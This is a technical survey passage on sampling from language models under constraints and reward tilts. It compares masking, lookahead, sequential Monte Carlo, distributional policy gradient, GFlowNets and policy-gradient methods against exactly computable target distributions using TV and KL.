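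Their corrected method draws several candidates for each particle and uses the candidates' average weight for resampling. In a test that rewarded toxic text, the share of toxic outputs was 0.3% for the base model, 2% for best-of-n, 25% for standard sequential Monte Carlo and about 40% for two versions of the corrected method. The higher shares show stronger steering, but without the target's own share of toxic texts, they do not show which method came closest to the target.

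Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion*, reduce the computation needed to estimate the values. The usual method is to complete each partly hidden text several times and average the tilts. In their protein task, more completions gave higher rewards but took proportionally longer. They instead train a network to predict the value, which adds less than 5% to the computation for one call to the base model. Their main comparison measures reward for a given amount of computing time, which again doesn't show how far the samples' distribution is from the target.

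In an exact test of diffusion samplers, the builder has to fix the number of steps before computing the target, and every sampler in the comparison has to use that number. Diffusion models reveal several tokens at once by drawing each independently, so the base model's output distribution depends on the number of steps. Suppose the training data contain only 00 and 11, in equal shares. Even a perfectly trained model would produce 01 or 10 half the time if it revealed both bits in one step, but never if it revealed them one at a time.

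## What fine-tuned samplers get wrong

Unlike the samplers in the previous section, a fine-tuned sampler can't correct its output by drawing more samples. Errors remain in every sample if the training objective penalised them only lightly or if the network could not represent the target.

### Two fits to the 17 strings

A very limited model shows how much the training objective matters. Suppose the model picks each of the five symbols independently, so it learns only five numbers, the probability of a 1 at each position. The constraint requires the later symbols to depend on the first, which this model cannot represent. The figures in this example are our own calculations, not published measurements.

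Reverse KL is finite only if the model never produces an invalid string. The best such model always starts with a 1 and chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability at each of the other four positions. This is the sampler from the scoring section that never returns 00000 but is otherwise correct. Its reverse KL is log(17/16), or 0.061 nats.

The best fit by forward KL matches the target's share of 1s at each position, which is 16/17 for the first and 8/17 for the others. This model can produce 00000, but it also produces strings such as 01000:

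| Fit | Probability of 00000 | Valid outputs | TV | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0 | 100% | 0.059 | infinite | 0.061 |
| Forward KL | 0.005 | 94.6% | 0.097 | 0.156 | infinite |

Each fit's divergence is infinite by the other's measure. The forward fit also produces 00000 only about one-thirteenth as often as it should. Discarding its invalid outputs would barely change that shortfall and would reduce its forward KL only to 0.100.

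Training by reverse KL can also stop far from the best fit. For example, a model that returns only 00000 and 10000, equally often, has a reverse KL of log(17/2), or 2.14. A much better model exists, but no small step improves this one. Adding any small chance of a 1 in a later position would produce some invalid strings and make the reverse KL infinite, and changing the first probability would raise it by making the two strings unequally likely.

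A network that reads the prefix can represent the 17-string target exactly. The same two errors occur with larger networks and more difficult targets, but it is harder to tell whether the objective, the network or the training data caused them.

### Distributional policy gradient

Minimising forward KL is ordinary training on texts sampled from the target. If rejection sampling can supply enough of them, no special method is needed. Training a new network on samples from a slower or unnormalised model is called distillation.

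When target samples are too rare, Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, draw texts from a proposal and weight them:

weight(y) = p(y) · tilt(y) / proposal(y)

The paper writes this weight as P(x)/q(x). For each text drawn, the method, called distributional policy gradient, moves the network's parameters in the direction that raises the text's log-probability, by an amount proportional to the weight. Averaged over many draws, this is the gradient of forward KL multiplied by Z. Z is a constant that affects only the step size, so the method doesn't require its value.

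REINFORCE, the standard policy gradient method, uses the reward in place of the weight. With a 0/1 reward, every valid draw counts equally, so the strings the network already produces most often get the most reinforcement. Dividing by the proposal's probability cancels this advantage.

The most obvious proposal is the network being trained. A text that this network produces too rarely then gets a large weight when it does appear. With the forward fit above as the proposal, 00000 has a weight of 6.8 and 10000 has a weight of 0.42, so one draw of 00000 counts as much as 16 draws of 10000. Parshakova and colleagues found that this version had difficulty converging, which they attribute partly to the proposal changing constantly. They therefore replaced the proposal with the current network only when that network did better on a separate set of validation strings.

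### What the motif experiments found

The motif task from the section on automata was the first test of these methods. Parshakova and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 500 to 20,000 strings that contained the motif, without giving it the true constraint, then learned a tilt that corrected the network's mistakes. The tilt could use several features of a string, including whether it contained the motif and irrelevant ones such as whether it began with a 0. They then drew 20,000 strings from the reweighted network by rejection sampling and trained a second network on them.

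The paper describes one run in detail, with the 14-bit motif and 5,000 training strings. The first network produced the motif in 4.5% of its strings. The learned tilt multiplied the probability of any string without the motif by e^−10.1, or about 0.00004, and gave the irrelevant features weights close to zero. The second network produced the motif in 95.9% of its strings. Its cross-entropy on test strings was 0.47 nats per symbol, down from 0.56 for the first.

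The exact entropy of 0.449 per symbol lets us convert these figures into forward KL per string and split it into the two parts from the scoring section:

| Network | Contains motif | Forward KL | Due to missing motif | Among strings with motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5% | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Second | 95.9% | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.6 |

Nearly all of the second network's remaining error lies among strings that contain the motif. The last column is approximate. The paper rounds cross-entropy to two decimals, which over 31 symbols gives an uncertainty of about ±0.16 nats. Estimating the motif frequencies from 2,000 draws adds about another 0.1 nats in the first row. Even so, the second network improved by producing the motif more often, and was probably no better than the first at giving strings with the motif their correct relative probabilities.

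If the first network omits the motif in 95.5% of strings and the learned tilt multiplies the probability of those strings by 0.00004, the reweighted distribution omits it in about 0.09%. The second network, which was trained to copy that distribution, omitted the motif in 4.1% of strings, nearly fifty times as often. The tilt was therefore good, and most of these failures arose when the researchers trained the second network.

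Across several motifs, the second network's cross-entropy averaged 19% above the true entropy with 500 training strings and 2% above with 20,000. The first network did just as well with 20,000 strings, so the extra steps helped only when data were scarce. For the 14-bit motif, a 2% excess would still be about 0.3 nats per string.

In the second paper, Parshakova and colleagues compared distillation with distributional policy gradient on three motifs, with two sets of features and two random seeds. The policy gradient's cross-entropy was on average 0.4% to 1.9% higher than distillation's, depending on the amount of training data, but its networks produced the motif 2% to 25% more often. A higher forward KL despite a higher success rate means that the error among strings with the motif is larger. Ranking the methods by their number of valid strings would have favored the policy gradient.

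Another run applied the policy gradient to the true target, with fair bits as the base model and the motif as a 0/1 tilt. The network's cross-entropy came very close to the exact entropy. This run is the cleanest test of the method because it has no error from a learned tilt.

### Words in GPT-2

In 2020, Khalifa and colleagues next applied distributional policy gradient to a pretrained language model, the smallest GPT-2, with 17 constraints: nine single words, four lists of words and four classifiers for properties such as positive sentiment. They had no validation texts from the target, so they replaced the proposal with the current network whenever the network's estimated forward KL was lower.

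In tests with "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", training was slower with a fixed proposal than with an updated one, and the gap was larger for rarer words. "Vampire" appears in about 9 of every 100,000 texts generated by GPT-2, so only about one in six batches of 2,048 texts contains the word, and the network learns nothing from the others.

The researchers compared their method with three others, which fail in different ways:

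- REINFORCE with the constraint as its reward soon satisfied the constraint almost every time, but it moved very far from GPT-2 and wrote repetitive phrases.
- REINFORCE with p(y) · tilt(y) as its reward has its optimum at the single most probable valid text. When the constraint was very positive sentiment, all 10,000 sampled texts were the same sentence.
- PPO with a KL penalty, a method that Ziegler and colleagues had introduced in 2019, satisfied the constraints slightly more often than distributional policy gradient but was less stable and less varied. On the same sentiment task, two sentences accounted for 7,978 of its 10,000 texts.

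Distributional policy gradient had the lowest forward KL from the target and produced the most varied texts, but its average success rate was still below 100% when training stopped.

Part of the gap between PPO and the target arises because PPO with a KL penalty trains toward the exponential tilt, which leaves invalid texts some probability, while the researchers measured PPO's distance from the conditioned distribution. They also set PPO's desired distance from GPT-2 to 6 nats, although a sampler that always writes "amusing" must be at least 9.7 nats away. That minimum is −log Z for a word that appears in 6 texts in 100,000.

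For the same reason, a small distance from GPT-2 is not always a good sign. A sampler that always writes "Canada" must be at least 6.2 nats from GPT-2, but one that writes it half the time can be as close as 2.4 nats. Comparing two samplers by their distance from the base model is therefore fair only if their success rates are similar.

Khalifa and colleagues also checked whether more target samples would solve the problem. Their million-text sample included 4,600 texts containing "amazing". They set aside 500 of these for validation and trained GPT-2 directly on the rest. These were exact samples from the target, so neither the reward nor the weights could have introduced an error. The validation loss was lowest when only 56% of the network's texts contained "amazing". Further training raised this share but also made the network memorise its training texts.

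When 56% of a sampler's texts are valid, the invalid ones alone add 0.58 nats to the forward KL. A sampler that is poor on its own can still be a useful proposal, because discarding its invalid texts would remove those 0.58 nats and take fewer than two draws per valid text, compared with more than 200 for unmodified GPT-2.

Another experiment required half of the generated biographies to be about women. A GPT-2 model that the researchers had trained on Wikipedia biographies produced 7.4%, and the final model reached 36.7%. The requirement applies to the whole distribution rather than to each text, but the target still has the exponential form, with a weight learned to give the right average. The researchers stopped adjusting the weight once the squared error was below 0.01, so the target's own share could be off by up to 10 percentage points. The sampler may therefore be responsible for all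 of the 13-point shortfall or for only a small part of it.

### Generative flow networks

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to build an object step by step so that the probability of each finished object is proportional to a given score. For text written from left to right, a common training rule is

log Z + log q(y) = log(p(y) · tilt(y))

where q is the network and Z is an extra number that it learns. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides. If the sides agree for every text, q is the target. The training texts can come from any source, since the rule has to hold for all of them. Objects such as graphs can often be built in several orders, so the general rule also includes the probability of each order.

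da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou (2026), in *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference*, study what happens when the network cannot tell two situations apart. In their simplest example, the target gives two finished graphs probabilities of α and 1 − α. The last step adds one of two edges, but a common type of graph network gives both edges the same score because their surroundings look identical. The network therefore picks each graph half the time, whatever the target, and its TV is |α − 1/2|. With α at 0.9, the TV is 0.4, and no amount of training can reduce it.

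Networks that can in principle distinguish two situations may still take a long time to learn how. In another test, an agent moves along a line of numbered positions and can stop at any of them. Two positions have a thousand times the score of the others. At one of these the agent should usually stop, but at the next it should usually move on. An ordinary network needed about 100 times as many training steps to learn to distinguish these neighbouring positions as a network with a memory of the path so far.

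The researchers compared the two designs on sequences as well. In the artificial tasks, there are six symbols and each sequence's score is a sum of contributions from its positions. The DNA tasks use measurements of how strongly a protein binds to each sequence. The figures are average TVs over subsets small enough to compute:

| Task | Ordinary network | Network with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 8 symbols | 0.084 | 0.011 |
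| 16 symbols | 0.165 | 0.024 |
| 32 symbols | 0.243 | 0.055 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.165 | 0.135 |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.175 | 0.130 |

The ordinary network's error nearly tripled between 8 and 32 symbols, although the scoring rule stayed equally simple. Memory helped much less on DNA, where the scores come from measurements instead of a formula. Da Silva and colleagues prove that, under the usual training rule, the best policy does not need to remember the path, so memory helps by making that policy easier to learn or represent.

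An average over subsets is not the same as the TV over all sequences. For these tasks, the researchers could have measured the distance more directly. There are only 65,536 DNA sequences of eight letters and about a million of ten, few enough to list. In the artificial tasks, the score of a sequence is a sum of terms u(i) · v(symbol at position i), so for length n

Z = 6ⁿ⁻¹ · (sum of all u) · (sum of all v)

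The same reasoning gives the value of every prefix and therefore an exact sampler. One could use its samples to estimate the forward KL at length 32 or beyond, where there are too many sequences to list.

### Policy gradients and the missing entropy

Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, did list every object in their three small tasks: a grid with 160,000 cells, the same 65,536 DNA sequences, and 161,051 strings that represent small molecules. They computed the exact TV on each task throughout training.

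They wanted to know why PPO, which is widely used to fine-tune language models, had failed in the 2021 paper that introduced GFlowNets. PPO had concentrated on a few high-scoring objects. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues explain that its objective had no entropy term, which makes the highest-scoring object the optimum. To sample in proportion to the scores, it must maximise

average of log(score) + entropy of q = log Z − KL(q‖target)

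This is the identity from the introduction with β equal to 1 and a uniform base model, and the entropy term serves as the KL penalty. Without that term, a sampler that always returns 00000 would score as well as the target in the 17-string task, since both always satisfy the constraint. For objects that can be built in several orders, the objective also needs a reward at each intermediate step, which the 2021 experiment left out too.

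A second error appears only when PPO reuses each batch of samples for several rounds of updates. The network's entropy changes during these rounds, but the usual method keeps the entropy term from the start of the batch. The corrected version subtracts the KL divergence between the new and old next-step distributions, with a fixed weight of 1. With 4 rounds per batch, leaving out the correction made little difference. With 16 or 32, the uncorrected version stopped improving at a higher TV than the corrected one, most visibly on the grid.

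The method needs PPO's clipping as well as the correction. Clipping limits how much a single batch can change the network, and without it training was unstable with 8 rounds and failed with 16 or 32. With both the correction and clipping, the method matched or beat the established GFlowNet methods on all three tasks. VarGrad, one of those GFlowNet methods, came close on the DNA sequences and molecules but failed on the grid, so a comparison on only the first two tasks would not have shown its weakness.

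### Training models to sample what they state

Exact targets have also exposed errors in current instruction-tuned models. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, described probability distributions to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and asked for one draw at a time. For a coin that should land heads with probability 0.005, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. The model could usually identify the distribution and its parameters, so the error did not come from misreading the request.

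The target is a distribution given in the prompt, not a reweighting of the model's own outputs, but the scoring is the same. For 27 targets with at most 12 outcomes, the researchers computed the model's probabilities exactly. The median total variation distance from the target was 0.37 before training and 0.09 after.

Their method builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares every answer's reward with the group average. The natural reward would be how closely the whole group matches the target. But every answer in the group would then get the same reward, and subtracting the average would leave zero for all of them. Arabi and colleagues instead reward each answer by

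2 · (target probability of its outcome − share of the other answers with that outcome)

Suppose the target is a fair coin and 40 of 64 answers are heads. Each head gets a reward of 2 · (1/2 − 39/63), or −0.24, and each tail gets 2 · (1/2 − 23/63), or +0.27. On average, training on these rewards is gradient descent on the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target's. Subtracting the group average pushes the model slightly toward fewer outcomes, which can shift the optimum by at most 0.016 in total variation distance with groups of 64.

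Two simpler rewards failed. One divided the answers into subgroups, gave each answer its subgroup's score and compared the subgroups. It left the median TV at its starting value of 0.55 on the training targets outside the Zipf family, whose distributions have a few common outcomes and many rare ones. Because the score comes from a small sample, it includes the error floor described in the scoring section, and a model can sometimes improve its expected score by never producing rare outcomes.

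The other reward kept only the sign of the difference. It worked about as well as the full reward on most targets, but on Zipf targets it ended with a median TV of 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full reward. In a group of 64, an outcome with a target probability of 0.001 counts as too rare if no other answer has it and as too common if even one does. The two cases are equally likely when the model's probability p satisfies (1 − p)⁶³ = 1/2, which gives p = 0.011, eleven times the target.

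Even with the full reward, some rare outcomes remained far too common after training. The biased coin landed heads with probability 0.041, about eight times too often. This is probably because squared differences give small probabilities little weight, so an error of 0.036 contributes only 0.0013.

Training directly on the target probabilities, which minimises forward KL, fitted the training targets better. But it lowered the model's score by 10 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 23 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions. With the new reward, the scores changed by 0.1 and 1.6 points.

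The gains carried over only partly to types of distribution absent from training. On these, the median excess TV, which is TV minus the error floor of a perfect sampler, fell from 0.589 to 0.376. Training directly on the probabilities brought it to 0.406, and choosing the best sampling temperature for each target brought it to 0.478. A low TV on the training targets is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to sample from stated distributions in general.

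### Targets that no training can reach

Some targets are easy to score, but a network that generates text from left to right can't match them. Both 2019 papers by Parshakova and colleagues mention cryptographic constraints as an extreme case, and Khalifa and colleagues suggest a constraint based on a hash function. None of them ran the experiment, but a small example is enough to explain the argument.

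A cryptographic hash function turns any text into bits that look random, although the same text always gives the same bits. Suppose the base model writes a string of 30 fair bits, and the string is valid if the first bit of its hash is 0. Checking a string takes a fraction of a second. About half of all strings are valid, so Z is close to 1/2, and rejection sampling takes about two draws on average.

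A network trained on valid strings has almost nothing to learn from the early positions. With ten bits still to come, a prefix has 1,024 possible endings, and the share that are valid is typically within a few percentage points of one half. The correct probabilities for each early bit are therefore almost the same as the base model's. Near the end, the valid share differs sharply between prefixes, but the network can use this only if it can predict the hash, which it can't learn to do from examples as long as the hash bits look random. In practice, training would leave the network close to the base model, with a TV of about 0.5 and a forward KL of about log 2. The network could memorise its training strings, but that would not help with new ones.

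The learned tilt in the motif experiments would not have this difficulty if one of its features recorded whether the hash bit was 0, because a few strings would be enough to show that the feature mattered. The reweighted distribution would then match the target, but the network trained to copy that distribution would fail to do so.

A large enough network could still represent this target, because it could compute the hash internally. That is no longer possible if each text must instead consist of a hash value followed by a string with that hash, assuming the hash function is hard to invert. A left-to-right sampler has to write the hash value first and then find a matching string, which hash functions are designed to make infeasible. A program that can work in the other order can easily draw an exact sample by picking the string at random, computing its hash and putting the hash in front.

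## Whether results carry over to open-ended generation

Exact tasks use short strings, few symbols and often a hand-written base model, whereas developers want to know how a sampler will behave with a large model and ordinary text. Three findings from an exact task might carry over, and each needs its own evidence: that a sampler fails, roughly how badly it fails, and that one sampler is better than another.

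### Whether the failure still exists

Masking is exact only if all permitted tokens have the same value, and the proof applies to any model and vocabulary. Ordinary text almost never meets that condition, so masking almost always introduces some error, but it is not yet known whether the error is large enough to notice.

Rohatgi and colleagues come closest to comparing the same two samplers on both a task with an exactly known target and open-ended text. On the three-letter task, their backtracking walk had a lower KL divergence from the exact target than token-by-token guidance did.

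Their next task used the small transformer they had trained on balanced strings of 32 brackets. They fixed the first 16 brackets, all of them round and therefore unusual in the training data, and let each sampler write the rest. They trained a value function on 10,000 of the transformer's completions and drew 3,000 strings from each sampler, without checking the true constraint at the end:

| Sampler | Average steps | Valid | Different valid strings |
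|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-by-token guidance | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Backtracking walk | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| Walk with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 candidates for each token | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |

Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, which saves steps. The last two samplers draw several candidates for each token and keep the one with the highest estimated value. With 32 candidates, all the valid outputs were the same string.

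The researchers recorded the positions of the opening brackets to better approximate a distance from the target. They used 12 beginnings that the base model completes correctly 1% to 10% of the time, gave both samplers the true constraint at the last position, and compared 1,000 strings from each with 10,000 exact samples. With the fully trained value function, the average error was 0.39 for guidance and 0.25 for the walk, which did better on all 12 beginnings. The walk with momentum did no better than guidance here, although it had produced more valid strings than the ordinary walk in the other test.

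Position counts are a weaker measure than KL because they can be identical for two samplers that have no strings in common. For example, a sampler that returns only 01 and 10, equally often, has the same counts as one that returns only 00 and 11, equally often. The exact target could have been computed, since at most 439,296 valid completions remain once the first 16 brackets are fixed, and a small transformer can score them all.

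The task also gives some evidence about the mechanism. For one beginning, the first fatal mistake under guidance most often came at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth of 17 positions, and the average estimated value dropped soon afterwards. The walk was designed for this situation, where the value estimate reflects a mistake just after the sampler has made it.

The third task used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained model with about 150,000 tokens. The prompt showed a Python function that appends an item to a list and asked for a one-line test of it. An output was valid if it contained exactly one well-formed test. Rohatgi and colleagues compared 1,000 valid outputs from each sampler with 1,000 from the target on three measures:

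| Measure | Guidance | Walk |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the lengths of the lists | 92.2 ± 6.6 | 69.8 ± 8.0 |
| Error in the share of strings among the items | 0.014 ± 0.003 | 0.016 ± 0.003 |
| Share of lists that were different | 37.0% ± 0.4 | 37.4% ± 0.3 |

The ranges are standard errors. The walk does better only on list length, by about two standard errors of the difference. In a related experiment, the walk produced more valid tests than guidance when the value network received an average over all the tokens so far, but not when the network received information from the last token only. The benefit of backtracking can therefore depend on the design of the value function, even if the model and the text stay the same.

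In the last task, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". Instead of a trained value function, the task used α^(tokens left) as the estimate for a prefix without an "e", with α between 0.1 and 0.5. With this estimate, guidance reduces to ordinary masking for any α, while α controls how often the walk deletes tokens. One masked text in the paper contains "two hamburgars", presumably because the mask blocked the usual spelling after the model had begun the word.

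GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged which of two texts was more coherent, and a larger Qwen model computed the average log-probability per token. The walk did better on both measures over a broad range of α. Its log-probability advantage grew as the texts lengthened from 8 to 32 tokens, while its win rate rose between 8 and 16 tokens and then stayed about the same.

Neither measure gives the distance from the target, because a sampler that always returned the same fluent sentence could score best on both. Here too, the researchers could have used a better measure by estimating masking's forward KL from exact samples. The base model avoided "e" in 6 of 10,000 attempts, so getting 1,000 exact samples would take about 1.7 million short texts.

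The results on all four tasks support the claim that guidance still makes mistakes that backtracking can repair. However, the measures get weaker across the tasks, from KL to position counts, then to a few summary statistics, and finally to another model's preferences. The results give little information about how far either sampler is from the target in open text.

### Whether it has the same size

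Nie and colleagues measured masking on the same 988 balanced bracket strings with two base models. The total variation distance (TV) was 0.418 with a small artificial model and 0.996 with Qwen3-8B. The constraint did not change, so the base model must account for the difference.

With Qwen3-8B, nearly all of the target's probability is on the empty string, because after opening a bracket the model almost never writes a permitted string and then ends its output. The TV is therefore practically 1 minus the probability that masking returns the empty string. Calculated without sampling, the TV was 0.999948, so masking stops immediately about 5 times in 100,000. At the start, the mask permits only an opening bracket or the end symbol, and masking keeps the ratio of the model's probabilities for the two. Qwen3-8B must therefore be about 19,000 times as likely to open a bracket as to stop.

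A model may rarely produce valid sequences for reasons that have little to do with grammar. For instance, if the task accepts only single-bracket tokens, a model that tends to generate tokens containing several brackets will rarely succeed.

The two figures for Qwen3-8B also come from different procedures. The 0.996 was estimated from 5,000 draws, with a 95% interval of 0.994 to 0.998. If the target was equally concentrated in that run, about 20 of the draws were empty. At the rate in the later calculation, we would expect 0.26 empty draws. Chance cannot explain that gap, so something else must have differed, most likely the prompt. The reported probabilities of a valid string also differ (about 10⁻⁷ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁸).

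With Qwen3-8B, the TV is above 0.99 because masking gets one decision wrong, which is whether to write anything at all. With the artificial model, the target covers many strings, and masking shifts probability toward the longer ones. The higher TV therefore does not mean that masking distorts long bracket strings more than twice as badly on a real model.

The JSON records give a fairer comparison, because their targets are less extreme. These are the TVs of masking on four sets of records:

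| Valid strings | Artificial base model | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.247 | 0.421 |
| 18 | 0.823 | 0.174 |
| 24 | 0.843 | 0.681 |

The set with 18 strings has one of the two largest errors with the artificial model and the smallest with Qwen3-8B. The set with four strings has the smallest error with the artificial model and the second largest with Qwen3-8B. The prompt also matters. With three wordings for each set, Qwen3-8B's average was 0.405 and its lowest result was 0.119. A developer who needs to know the size of the error has to measure it with the model and prompt they will use.

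### Whether the better sampler stays better

One-step lookahead, whose cheapest version reuses probabilities that the model has already computed, shows how a ranking can reverse. Nie and colleagues report these TVs:

| Task | Base model | Masking | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, up to 12 symbols | Artificial | 0.456 | 0.419 |
| Brackets, up to 16 symbols | Artificial | 0.418 | 0.359 |
| Brackets, up to 16 symbols | Qwen3-8B | 0.99995 | 0.032 |
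| JSON, 3 strings | Artificial | 0.577 | 0.604 |
| JSON, 4 strings | Artificial | 0.247 | 0.008 |
| JSON, 18 strings | Artificial | 0.823 | 0.846 |
| JSON, 24 strings | Artificial | 0.843 | 0.880 |
| Six other JSON formats, average | Qwen3-8B | 0.462 | 0.548 |
| Eight other JSON formats, average | Qwen3-8B | 0.547 | 0.539 |

The bracket results favor using lookahead, but the results on the JSON records usually favor leaving it out. Even on the same 988 bracket strings, lookahead removes 14% of the error with one base model and 97% with the other, although the Qwen3-8B run used a variant of the method. With Qwen3-8B, lookahead has only one important decision to correct.

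The reversal persisted when the researchers repeated the JSON tests with the artificial model at two lower temperatures. Lookahead again helped only on the set with four strings. Because low-compute lookahead reuses old probabilities, the ranking depends on how much one token changes the probabilities after it. Results from tasks where the size of this change never varies cannot predict how well lookahead will do elsewhere.

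Nie and colleagues also tried their correction on open JSON formats with free text and numbers, whose valid strings can't all be listed. They generated texts for 50 prompts per format and compared rough summaries of them with summaries of ordinary masked output. The average distance on one summary fell from 0.229 to 0.223, though it rose for one format. But the masked output is biased, so getting closer to it is not an improvement. They treat the run only as a check that the software works.

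### Task scores and closeness to the target

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* examines whether samplers that come closer to the target also do better on four practical tasks: writing formal goals for a planning program, designing molecules, writing Python code for data science, and turning questions into database queries. All but the Python task have a grammar, and all four have a slower check, such as running the unfinished program to see whether it fails.

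The simplest method that uses both signals generates masked texts and reweights them by the slower check. A weight correction then makes up for the bias of masking, and resampling copies promising partial texts during generation. With ten texts in parallel, the scores were:

| Task | Masking and check | With weight correction | With resampling too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning goals | 0.289 | 0.257 | 0.419 |
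| Molecules | 0.392 | 0.404 | 0.577 |
| Data science | – | 0.346 | 0.407 |
| Database queries | 0.581 | 0.618 | 0.620 |

The scores are accuracies, except for molecules, where they measure resemblance to drugs. The drop from 0.289 to 0.257 is within the margin of error.

The researchers measured closeness to the target with the score from the section on word constraints, an estimate of log Z minus the reverse KL. Because Z differs between problems, these scores can't be averaged across them, so the researchers chose the problem with the median accuracy in each task and ran each method on it 100 times.

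They conclude that better performance goes with a better approximation, but the results for closeness and score agreed in only four of seven comparisons. Resampling improved both for planning goals and data science, and changed neither for database queries. For molecules, it greatly raised the score without significantly changing closeness. The weight correction improved closeness on all three tasks with a grammar, but raised the score significantly only for database queries.

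Some of the mismatch could come from the choice of problem, since a single problem may not represent a whole task. The results are still a reason to prefer samplers that follow the target, because the weight correction never significantly lowered a score. But they don't let us predict that a sampler closer to the target will score higher. The researchers also note that the weight correction helped less than the other components and suggest that masking's bias may be milder in these tasks than in ordinary prose.

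### The case for relying on exact tasks

The strongest argument for transfer is that the error formulas depend on the value function and the base probabilities, not on vocabulary size. For example, masking would make as large an error between two words in a novel as it does on the first symbol of the 17-string task, if the base model gave both words equal probability and one was 16 times as likely to lead to a valid ending.

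An exact result therefore carries over as a conditional statement that a sampler makes a given error wherever the values have a given pattern. We can check the condition on a real model by completing each of a few prefixes many times and comparing success rates. The two-prompt experiments by Golowich and colleagues support this approach, because the sampling error followed the quantities they had identified in their theory.

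### The case against

One difficulty is that TV works well as a measure on short strings but becomes uninformative on long ones. In the example with a 10% error in the value function, TV was 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.98 for 10,000. When TV is close to 1, we can hardly use it to tell a fair sampler from a terrible one.

Different texts can also have the same meaning. Suppose the target splits its probability equally between two database queries that differ only in capitalisation, and a sampler always returns the same one. The TV is 0.5, but no user would see a difference. Grouping texts by meaning can only reduce TV or leave it unchanged, so distances between exact strings tend to overstate the differences that matter. This problem doesn't show up in most small tasks, because each of their strings means something different. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential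 Monte Carlo* groups outputs by meaning and adds up the weights in each group. For the full method, the correlation between a group's weight and its score was 0.37 for data science and about 0.8 for the other tasks.

The most serious objection concerns the reward. In an exact task it is correct by definition, but in practice it usually comes from a model that has learned to imitate human judgements and has exploitable mistakes. Take the three-bit strings again, with a learned reward under which each additional 1 doubles the tilt. Suppose people agree with it on every string except 111, which they like no more than 000. The TVs of three samplers are then:

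| Sampler | From the learned target | From the target people want |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sampler | 0 | 0.246 |
| Best of 2 | 0.083 | 0.184 |
| Base model | 0.241 | 0.225 |

The perfect sampler ranks last, below even the unmodified base model, when we measure against what people want, because it exploits the mistake about 111 most fully.

Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, analyse this gap for cases in which the true reward takes too many resources to use and several less demanding rewards stand in for it. For weak tilts, they prove that the forward KL from the true target to the substitute target is about half the variance, under the base model, of the difference between the two log-tilts. In the three-bit example, this approximation gives 0.24 nats, while the exact KL is 0.20 nats.

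Sargood and colleagues also identify two problems with proxy rewards that a better sampler cannot fix. First, they prove that any combination of proxy rewards predicts the true reward with a mean squared error at least as large as the variance in true reward that remains once all the proxy scores are known. If two texts get identical proxy scores but differ in true reward, no combination can tell them apart. Second, they give an example in which one candidate beats another on every proxy reward and still has a lower true reward.

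These objections weaken the inference that samples closer to the target are better for the user, which needs separate evidence about the reward. They give no reason to doubt that a sampler failed.

### Changing one feature at a time

One task from Rohatgi and colleagues forbids "c" in strings of three letters, and another forbids "e" in English text. Masking is exact on the first task but produces misspellings such as "hamburgars" on the second. The tasks differ in base model, vocabulary, length and measure, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters. Researchers could find out by moving from one task to the other in smaller steps and writing down a prediction before each step.

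Start with ten letters and a uniform base model, and change only the chance of a c. Keep it at 1/3 for the first letter. After that, let it be 0.1 after an a and 0.5 after a b, with a and b sharing the rest equally. Masking still chooses a and b equally often. But a is now safer, so under the target each letter except the last is an a with probability

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64

Masking should therefore produce too many b's, with a total variation distance of 0.34. Lookahead that reuses the same probabilities should not help, because the same two letters are permitted after either choice. Lookahead with new probabilities gives a and b the correct weights, 0.9 and 0.5.

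As the next step, let the chance of a c depend on the letter two places back, and keep it at 1/3 for the first two letters. The damage from a b now appears one letter later, where one-step lookahead cannot detect it. The predicted TVs are:

| Chance of a c | Masking | Lookahead, reused probabilities | Lookahead, new probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Depends on the previous letter | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
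| Depends on the letter two places back | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Each row differs from the one above it in a single feature, and the table covers all three claims: whether masking fails, by how much, and which sampler is best. Later steps can approach open text in the same way:

1. Train a small transformer on strings from the last base model and compute the target from the transformer's own probabilities. This takes calls on only 1,023 prefixes. The distances should stay close to those in the table, and a larger change would point to what the network learned.
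2. Keep the same valid strings but use a pretrained model. Predict the TV from the values of a and b at the first few positions, then compute it from the full list.
3. Move to 32 tokens of English without "e", and estimate the forward KL of masking and lookahead from exact samples. If most of the trouble comes from the very next token, as in "hamburgars", lookahead with new probabilities should remove much of the error. If it does not, the consequences arrive later.
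4. Replace the rule with a classifier that has learned it from examples. The true rule is still available, so the researcher can measure the distance from both targets. The prediction is that extra computation keeps reducing the distance from the learned target, while the share of texts that really avoid "e" stops rising.

From the third step onward, the backtracking walk needs substitutes for the exact distance to the target, because we cannot directly compute its probability of producing a given text. Applying those substitutes in the earlier steps as well would help check them, since the exact distances are available there. If a judge model ranks the samplers differently from KL on ten-letter strings, its ranking on English sentences is not evidence of closeness to the target.
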